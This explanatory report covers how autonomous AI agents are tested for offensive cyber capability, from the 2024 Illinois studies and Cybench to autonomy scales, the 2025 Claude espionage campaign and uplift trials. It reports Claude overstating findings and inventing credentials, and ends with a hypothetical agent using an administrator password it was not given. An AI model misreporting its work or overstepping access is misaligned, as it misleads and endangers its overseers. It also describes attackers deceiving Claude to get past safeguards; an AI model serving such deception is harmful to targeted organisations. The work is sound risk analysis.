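# Autonomous AI Agents in Cybersecurity: What They Can Do Without Human Direction and How It Is Measured

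## Background: AI agents, security flaws and how attacks are tested

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a program that runs code. It works towards a goal in a loop until it finishes or its budget runs out. In cybersecurity, defenders use agents to find weak points in software before anyone else does. Intruders can use agents in the same way, so since 2024 university groups, AI companies and governments have been measuring how much of an attack an agent can carry out without human guidance. Agents have become much more capable in that time. In February 2024 the best agent could break into most of a small set of test websites. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which the company behind ChatGPT released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit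 them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it why a computer's disk is full, it can only list likely causes. An agent can investigate the disk because it combines the model with software that extracts a command from the model's reply, runs it and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. Most researchers call this software a scaffold, and some call it a harness. In the disk example, the agent lists the folders, finds one that is far too large, opens it, sees thousands of old log files, deletes them and checks the free space again.

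Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wrote the loop down exactly, for agents that attempt security puzzles. At step $t$ the model reads its memory $m_t$ and writes a response $r_t$, which contains an action $a_t$ (a command). The scaffold executes that action, which changes the state of the computer from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and yields an observation $o_t$, such as the text the command printed. Then the scaffold updates the memory and the next step begins:

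$$r_t, a_t = \text{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \text{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \text{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or reaches a fixed number of steps. None of the three lines requires human input. Without the scaffold, a person would have to type each command and paste the result back, which is roughly how people use a chatbot.

A test result reflects both the model and its scaffold, even where a headline names only the model. In the Cybench agent, the memory held the original instructions and only the last three responses and observations, so anything older was lost unless the model had repeated it in its running notes. The same model could score differently with a different memory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success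 rate on ordinary software engineering tasks by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. The gap has since shrunk.

### Flaws, footholds and the stages of an intrusion

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, like a faulty latch on a back door. An *exploit* is the working code or actions that make use of the flaw, like the particular shove that opens the door. A person can know about a vulnerability and still fail to exploit it.

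A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. Once researchers report a flaw, the maintainers can repair it, and many such flaws then go into the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database. But a repair protects only the people who install it, so a flaw can be public and still open on some systems. Security researchers call such a flaw a *one-day*.

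An attack seldom ends with breaking into one machine. A *foothold* is access to one machine inside a network, from which an attack can continue. Security professionals divide an intrusion into broad stages, whose names vary slightly between lists: reconnaissance, initial access, discovery, privilege escalation, lateral movement (from one machine to another), and finally data theft or service disruption.

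Testers check for these skills in two main ways. A *capture-the-flag task*, or CTF, is a self-contained puzzle in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. Zhang and colleagues noted that a CTF task typically demonstrates one skill, while real hacking can chain several vulnerabilities together. A high CTF score is therefore good evidence that an agent has individual skills, but weak evidence that it can combine them in a whole attack.

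### The experiments of 2024

In February 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois published the first systematic test of agents as attackers, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. They built sandboxed websites with 15 vulnerabilities, ranging from easy to hard, and tested ten language models on them. Each model had a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and six public documents about web security. Nobody told the agents which flaw to look for. Each had five tries of up to ten minutes per vulnerability, and the vulnerability counted as hacked if at least one try worked.

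GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, succeeded on 11 of the 15 (73.3%). GPT-3.5 succeeded on one, and the eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, succeeded on none. These results required only one success in five attempts, and GPT-4 succeeded in only 42.7% of single attempts. Fang and colleagues defended the rule on the ground that an attacker needs to get in only once. That is fair if the attacker can try again unnoticed, but less so if the first failure raises an alarm. Without the documents and the detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%. When tested on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained, the agent found one vulnerability.

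The Illinois group expected open-weight models to become capable of such attacks with further tuning. It also expected the cost to fall from its estimate of about $10 per website, compared with $80 for a human analyst. The first expectation has held up well. According to external data cited by AISI, open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones by 2025. The experiment is now of historical interest because models have improved so much since. In AISI's own cyber tests, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. AISI also tested its first model that could complete tasks requiring ten years of human experience in 2025.

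In April 2024 the same group moved from test websites, which are easy targets, to real software. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 published flaws in open-source programs, reproduced them in a sandbox and gave the agent the public description of each. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when one success in five attempts was enough, as in the earlier tests, and its success rate on a single attempt was 40%. The other nine models and two widely used open-source vulnerability scanners scored zero, although the comparison with the scanners is weaker than it looks because several of the flaws were in kinds of software that they cannot examine. Memory of the training data does not explain GPT-4's result, because the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after that data ended.

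When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate dropped from 87% to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. It still identified the right vulnerability a third of the time, so some failures came from not finding the flaw and others from not being able to exploit it. The researchers concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. They also noticed that the agent tended to settle on one type of attack and never go back to try another, and suggested that a planning module and helper agents would improve its performance.

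Two months later, in June 2024, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), a paper from an overlapping group, bore them out. It described a planning agent that launches subagents, and reported up to 4.3 times the performance of earlier set-ups on 14 real vulnerabilities. "Zero-day" here means unknown to the agent. The flaws were already publicly known, so the experiment did not show agents discovering anything new. By 2026, however, OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra concerned flaws that nobody had known about.

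### Cybench and the end of the early benchmarks

The Illinois studies used 14 or 15 flaws each, and in the April study the researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked. A shared benchmark needed more tasks, automatic scoring and a measure of difficulty that did not depend on the researchers' opinion. Earlier public sets of CTF tasks came from school and university competitions, and outsiders could not run the harder collections at AISI and OpenAI. In August 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Stanford published Cybench, with 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. They rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it had taken, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

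That measure closely predicted the agents' results. Without hints, the best of the eight models tested solved only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. Because so many runs failed, Zhang and colleagues also split each task into subtasks with their own questions, so that a failed run still yielded some information. They intended the benchmark to "remain relevant for years to come".

Cybench lasted about twenty months as a test of the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the long report on testing that a laboratory issues with a new model. R&D World reproduced the scores, including 100 on Cybench, with the note "saturated". The newsletter writer kenhuangus adds that Anthropic used 35 of the Cybench challenges and that the model solved every one in every trial.

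A saturated benchmark can hide a large difference between two models, because both score near the maximum. The research group Epoch AI found this when it looked back at the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were so close to the maximum that the difference was hard to see. Newer tests where higher scores were still possible, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the difference more clearly.

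### Who runs the tests, and why the safeguards are often off

Four kinds of tester produce most of the evidence. AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, using methods that include CTF tasks and cyber ranges. It keeps the details of its riskiest tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete. Irregular is a private security company that tests models for the laboratories. The laboratories also test their own models, to which they have the best access, but they have an interest in the results.

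Many of these tests run with the developer's misuse filters disabled, because the filters can make a capable model look harmless. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version for the general public, comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests for help with an attack and stop the model from answering. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests with the classifiers on, while Mythos 5, with those filters lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world at the time. In ordinary use, Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a test run that way would partly measure the older model.

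A model's underlying ability matters because filters fail. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though for some kinds of request this took 40 times as much expert work for one model as for another released six months apart. Some customers are also deliberately given a model without the filters. A test with safeguards off overstates what an ordinary subscriber can get from the product, so measuring that requires a test with the filters on too. In early 2024 the distinction hardly mattered, because the Illinois group found that OpenAI's public service did nothing to block their agents.

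### The models of 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the two companies have mostly released in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small number of companies (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards*, 2026). It released the model more widely thirteen days later, along with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went first to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

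People with access to a model also may not have access to all of its capabilities. OpenAI said before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra that only a group of testers would get its most advanced cyber capabilities at first. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the model reached subscribers and developers on the day of its release. However, it came with stricter cyber safeguards that may get in the way of legitimate security testing, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026). For GPT-5.5, the clearest date is for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for security work, which *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber and Expands TAC Program* (ypyl, 2026) recorded on 1 May.

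| Model | Maker | Release | Type of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software (Project Glasswing) | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | By 1 May 2026 (date of GPT-5.5-Cyber) | Security variant announced as OpenAI widened its cyber access programme to government agencies and the financial sector | ypyl |
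| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Project Glasswing partners, with cyber safeguards lifted; Anthropic later suspended and then restored access | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June 2026 (preview); 9 July 2026 (wider launch) | A small number of companies, then general | The Hacker News; OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Daybreak organisations, then paying users and developers; strongest cyber capabilities restricted | OpenAI; Axios |
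| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Paying users and developers, with stricter cyber safeguards | Rojas; EconoTimes |

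## What it means for an agent to work on its own

An agent's autonomy is the share of an operation that it decides on and carries out without a person's guidance. An agent that proposes each command and waits for approval has little autonomy, while one that works for hours from one instruction and returns the finished result has a great deal. People also call a program autonomous when it merely runs unattended or is very good at hacking, so two claims about "autonomous attacks" may describe very different things.

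### Automation and capability

A conventional vulnerability scanner can run unsupervised, crawling a website and flagging anything that matches a list of known patterns. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, calls this automation and compares it to a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. On this view, an autonomous system must adapt to situations that its designers never programmed. An AI agent given the same website can decide which parts look promising, write a custom exploit and interpret the result. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy from automation by independent decision-making in unpredictable environments.

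Some systems fall in between. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs found and repaired flaws in software and attacked their rivals' systems without human supervision. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that these programs could handle only predefined program formats and types of flaw, and that their methods did not carry over to ordinary software and networks. The programs made real decisions, but in an environment that people had simplified for them. Agents built on language models can adapt to a much wider range of situations.

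Designers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, which is what it is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent that has to ask before running each command still has low autonomy.

People often give agents less freedom than the agents could use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. In the longest sessions, the time that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic inferred that better models did not fully explain it and that existing models could already work with more autonomy than they exercised. Capability still sets a limit, because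 an agent that keeps getting stuck can't work alone for long.

### A scale of autonomy, and two objections

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-level classification of autonomy in cybersecurity, which it describes as the first. Mayoral-Vilches then extended it to six levels, borrowing from those engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What people do | Example given in 2025 |
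|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing | Everything, without any computer tools | Impossible in practice |
| 1 | Manual | Nothing; ordinary tools carry out commands | Make every decision | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Plans and suggests | Carry out and supervise every action | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits in well-defined scenarios | Handle unexpected cases, check results, fix flaws | AutoPT, Vulnbot |
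| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Plans, scans, exploits and suggests fixes | Oversee | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | Everything, in all conditions | Nothing | None |

The scale is more useful to defenders than to people who are worried about attacks. Level 4 differs from Level 3 by adding mitigation, which means applying or suggesting fixes. Intruders don't need fixes, so an agent that broke into a network from start to finish could still be rated Level 3. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, the only example at Level 4.

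A system does not qualify for Level 5 if a person can veto its actions at any point. XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), is hard to classify under this rule. It topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where people report flaws for rewards. Its makers called it fully autonomous, although their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches takes this review as evidence that XBOW was only semi-autonomous. That seems right for the service as a whole, but the review came after XBOW had finished searching, and a criminal using the same system would not have to follow such a policy. When judging how dangerous a system is, it matters much less whether a person reviews its findings than whether a person directs the attack.

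The other objection is to scoring models for autonomy at all. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomy belongs to the whole system, which becomes autonomous when people delegate decisions to it, not when a language model is swapped in. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues) takes the idea further and scores the code that runs an agent on impact and oversight, without needing to run the model. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, reports that only one of 18 models could carry out a complete attack. On this view, that result belongs to each model together with its scaffold, tools and permissions.

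This is correct as a definition, but it matters less in practice than it used to. Dotterrer and colleagues note that agents at first needed specialised frameworks to complete a multi-stage attack, but that the strongest models increasingly manage attacks across several machines without them. If an off-the-shelf scaffold is enough, the model accounts for most of the difference between an agent that can work alone and one that can't.

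### Five questions for a tester

A single level hides which decisions people kept for themselves. A tester can ask about those decisions one at a time:

1. Who chose the target? In tests it is nearly always the tester. One AISI prompt told the agent to compromise three networks and retrieve a flag, and another listed the available tools, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A test like this can show that an agent carries out an attack alone, but not that it would pick a worthwhile victim.
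2. Who gave the agent its foothold? A tester can start the agent on a machine inside the network, plant a flaw for it to find, or do neither. Two models solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, although it had no planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) has the details).
3. Who recovered from errors? Restarting a frozen program is a small contribution. Telling the agent to give up on one machine and try another may be the most important decision of the whole attack. So a count of interventions is of little use without a record of what people actually said.
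4. Who approved each stage? An approval is only a real decision if the person has the knowledge to refuse and sometimes does.
5. Who judged success? In a CTF task the flag settles it. A real network has no flag, so someone has to check that a stolen password works or that a "secret" document is really secret.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known hard case is an attack that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks, and Anthropic attributed the operation to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

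The attackers built a framework that divided the work among many instances of Claude, and they deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Claude then surveyed the networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the step from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic estimated that people were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign and that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

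Anthropic derived that headline percentage from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) Nobody can direct several actions a second, so the tempo is good evidence that no person was steering each step. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because an ordinary script can be just as fast. Anthropic also noted that the model took in far more data than it put out as text. This is better evidence of autonomy, because it suggests that the model was analysing the stolen material itself rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

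Neither clue is enough to calculate a percentage, though, and Anthropic doesn't say what its percentage is a share of. The full report refers to "tactical" work, whereas the shorter account refers to the campaign, which would also include choosing the targets and building the framework. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring the system behind it, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed between about 1% and 14% of the working time in these examples, while Anthropic estimates their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. Presumably the estimate covers more than these hours. Anthropic also says that it can see only the use of Claude, so any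 work the attackers did elsewhere wouldn't appear in its logs.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part of the system was building the framework, which people did. He thought the same operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. He called it the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but also "not fully automatic or fully agentic". *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, also says the framework mattered, because Claude Code could not have run the attack by itself. It adds that the people involved had moved from being operators to being supervisors. Dotterrer and colleagues, of the US Army's cyber institute, nevertheless call the campaign the first documented autonomous cyber attack.

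Outside experts doubted both the percentage and the word "autonomous". Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the case looked like "a hybrid model" and was closer to advanced automation, since people had to supervise the critical decisions and correct the AI's mistakes. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, found the attacks trivial but thought the critics were missing the main point, that the AI largely directed the sequence of attacks itself. CyberScoop quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complaining that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others check the story or detect similar attacks. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity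 agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but pointed out that nobody outside knew how often people had to intervene or how reliable the AI's output was.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the operators' interventions were remarks such as "yes, continue" or questions about whether Claude was sure. If the operators nearly always said yes, a one-line script could have replaced them, and the attack was in effect autonomous from the choice of target to the theft. But Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. The attackers had to check every result, so at least some of their reviews were real decisions. How often they refused or corrected the model would be a better measure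 of autonomy than the 80 to 90% figure, but Anthropic did not publish it.

On the five questions, people chose the targets, approved the stages and judged success. Once it had approval, Claude gained most of its footholds on its own, and both Claude and people helped recover from errors. Claude therefore had a great deal of autonomy in carrying out the attack but much less in directing it. It also fell short of the agents described in IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, which would run whole campaigns without meaningful human direction, at the level of today's top criminal groups.

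### Why uplift needs a different test

The attackers in that campaign were skilled people who used AI to do more. Governments also worry about unskilled people who use AI to do what they otherwise couldn't, and that calls for a different experiment. Call the success rate of people working without AI $p_H$, that of people working with AI $p_{HA}$, and that of an agent working without guidance $p_A$. Uplift is a difference between two groups of people:

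$$\text{uplift} = p_{HA} - p_H$$

A test of what an agent can do autonomously estimates $p_A$ and involves no human participants. A system can score high on this measure and low on uplift, or the reverse. A chatbot that explains things well may give a beginner a lot of uplift even though it cannot run commands. An agent that completes an attack alone may not raise an expert's success rate, because the expert would have succeeded anyway, though it may save the expert a week.

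AISI commissioned the US research organisation RAND to measure uplift in a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026, ranging from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and gave half of them access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three end-to-end attack chains.

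AI access made little clear difference to whether people completed a chain. It raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift because the AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though this difference was not significant either. Because of the models' safeguards, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests.

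A result that is not significant can still reflect a real effect, and this trial was small once divided by skill. If half of the participants were novices, for example, each group would have had about 39 of them, and at completion rates near 50% the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way. A real uplift of 18 points could easily fail the test. The failure on the harder chains is stronger evidence, because so few participants succeeded that the AI could not have helped much.

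Within months, the RAND team gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and help from chatbots. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only to work around frozen processes.

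This was not a second trial, and no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, which is plausible given the prompts but was not tested. The researchers changed both the model and the set-up, from a chatbot that advises to an agent that acts, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. In at least one run, the model did not start from scratch but exploited progress that a different model had already made on the target. These limitations do little to weaken the main result, because the gap is so large. Nearly all the people failed the harder challenges in a working day, whereas the agent solved every one of them in under an hour.

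### When the person only makes the request

In the follow-up, the person's contribution had shrunk to the request and an occasional restart. When that happens, $p_{HA}$ is roughly equal to $p_A$, and the formula for uplift becomes:

$$\text{uplift} \approx p_A - p_H$$

The agent now determines the first term, and the second depends only on people's skill without it. Suppose an agent solves a challenge every time. Without it, novices never succeed and technical people succeed 20% of the time. The uplift is then 100 points for novices and 80 for the technical group, and this gap is simply the difference in their starting skill. A laboratory could learn nearly as much about the agent by running it alone, for less money than an uplift study like this.

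Skill may still matter when people do more than ask. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams did worse. This is the opposite of RAND's pattern. However, the teams were not assigned at random, so the elite teams that chose to use agents may already have been unusually good. Experts may also get more out of an agent because they notice when it is wrong. Comparing experts who direct an agent with the same agent working alone would test this, because it measures how much the person adds to the AI, $p_{HA} - p_A$, which is close to zero when the person hardly affects the result.

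Evidence from real attacks also suggests that skill is becoming less of a barrier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that once separated state-sponsored hackers from lone criminals. Anthropic caught these cases on its own service, so they cannot show how common such attackers are.

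Uplift studies are still needed for the parts of an attack that people still carry out. A beginner has to think of using an agent, get past its refusals, pick a target and tell a real result from an invented one. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks like these, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders, and they recommend adding defenders who can detect an intrusion and respond while it is under way.

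## Why autonomy changes the risk

An agent that can run an attack by itself is a bigger worry than a chatbot that explains how to run one. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Attacks take skilled labour, which is scarce, and agents reduce the amount that each attack needs.
2. People can run many copies of an agent at once for little money.
3. Agents act faster than defenders respond.
4. Agents give people with few skills abilities that only experts used to have.
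5. An agent can do harm that nobody intended, by overstepping its instructions.

Premises 1 to 4 concern people who want to break into systems. Premise 5 would matter even if no criminal ever used an agent.

### Skilled labour

Some organisations have weak security and have never had a serious intrusion, simply because skilled intruders are few and have better targets. Agents could end that luck. Suppose that an attack takes $T$ hours of skilled technical work and that an agent takes over a share $s$ of it. People then need only $(1-s)T$ hours per attack, so in the same time they can carry out more attacks by a factor of

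$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign. If that figure is right, the same people could run five to ten times as many attacks.

But this assumes that technical labour is the only thing holding attackers back, and criminals also have to turn access into money. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's data and demands payment, has to negotiate with the victim and launder the proceeds. If that takes $M$ hours per attack and the agent is no help with it, the factor becomes

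$$\frac{T+M}{(1-s)T+M}$$

Suppose an attack takes a gang 100 hours of technical work and 50 hours of negotiating and laundering. If an agent does 90% of the technical work, the gang spends 60 hours on each attack instead of 150, so it can carry out 2.5 times as many. Even if the agent did all the technical work, the gang could only triple the number, because each attack would still take 50 hours.

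I think most of this objection holds for crimes that end in a payment, although a language model could presumably help with the negotiating too. It applies much less to spies and saboteurs. A saboteur only needs the victim's systems to stop working. A spy has to read what he steals, but in the 2025 campaign Claude had already sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. So attacks may increase most where nobody needs to collect a ransom.

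### Many copies at once

A human team can work on only a few targets at a time, whereas a team with agents can start as many runs as it can pay for. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) gives figures for two 2026 campaigns involving ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents for penetration testing and that attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state, which it calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX when it compromised the software supplier ConnectWise to reach the supplier's customers. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within a shared cloud service. The security company CrowdStrike linked the same tool to a campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China, which targeted more than 200 organisations,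 including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

Nine successes in 200 attempts is a success rate of less than 5%. If each attempt took a skilled team a week, nine victims would be a poor return on about four years' work. When attempts are cheap, the attackers can ignore the failures and still have nine victims. Attempts can be cheap even with the strongest models. KBY Technologies reports a median cost of $168 for each time GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network.

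One could object that copies of an agent are not like independent attackers. They run on the same model and tend to try the same things, so a defence that stops one may stop them all. This matters a great deal for a single target. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If copies of an agent attacking the same organisation all succeed or fail together, their combined chance of success stays at 5%. But when the copies attack different organisations, linked outcomes do not reduce the expected number of victims. With 200 targets and a 5% chance at each, that number is ten whether or not the outcomes are linked. The link only makes the total vary more between campaigns, so attackers may get no victims from one and dozens from the next.

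An AI company can also ban an attacker's account, which would stop all the copies at once, but only while the attacker depends on that company. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that attackers combine these tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

### Speed

In several of the ConnectWise attacks, Storm-0940 gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. A security team that reads its alerts every morning would find the intruders already in control. The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing the response afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

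The FBI is asking for something much simpler than an AI that runs the whole defence, so its request need not conflict with a warning from David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. He thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Cutting off a stolen password needs only a fixed rule, though the rule will sometimes cut off the wrong person, which is a nuisance in an office and could be dangerous in a hospital.

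The better objection to the premise is that speed makes agents conspicuous, since a burst of failed requests in the middle of the night should set off an alarm. Martin reports that the NCSC finds current attack tools noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier.

How much an agent's noise helps defenders depends on their alerting system. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. An organisation with only a basic system would get little benefit from the noise. Even with a good system, a person or an automated rule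 still has to act on the alert within those three hours.

### People with few skills

People can use a released attack tool even if they couldn't build one. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown.

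That shows how fast the tool spread, but not who was using it. Researchers and authorised testers also run ARTEX, and finding a control panel doesn't tell us how skilled its owner is. The attackers that Microsoft and CrowdStrike identified were both groups linked to China, not beginners. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also limited his warning to skilled users, saying that the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" makes it more likely that attackers will find and exploit flaws at scale, The Record reported.

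There are still reasons to expect the skill requirement to fall. In a 2024 statement published by the NCSC, Britain's National Crime Agency predicted that AI would lower the barriers to entry and increase the number of cyber criminals. RAND's follow-up experiment, in which simple prompts were enough, makes this more plausible. The FBI has also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX.

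Evidence about the attackers themselves is missing. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau's December warning identified no culprits and announced no arrests. Without knowing who the attackers were, nobody can say how many were novices. Of the four premises about attackers, this one has the least support from real attacks so far.

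### Harm without a malicious user

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failed backup. The agent lacks permission to open a folder, so it finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file and uses it. Finding and using a password this way are two standard steps of an intrusion, and the agent took them even though nobody wanted an intrusion. An agent with greater cybersecurity capabilities has more ways to get around such obstacles.

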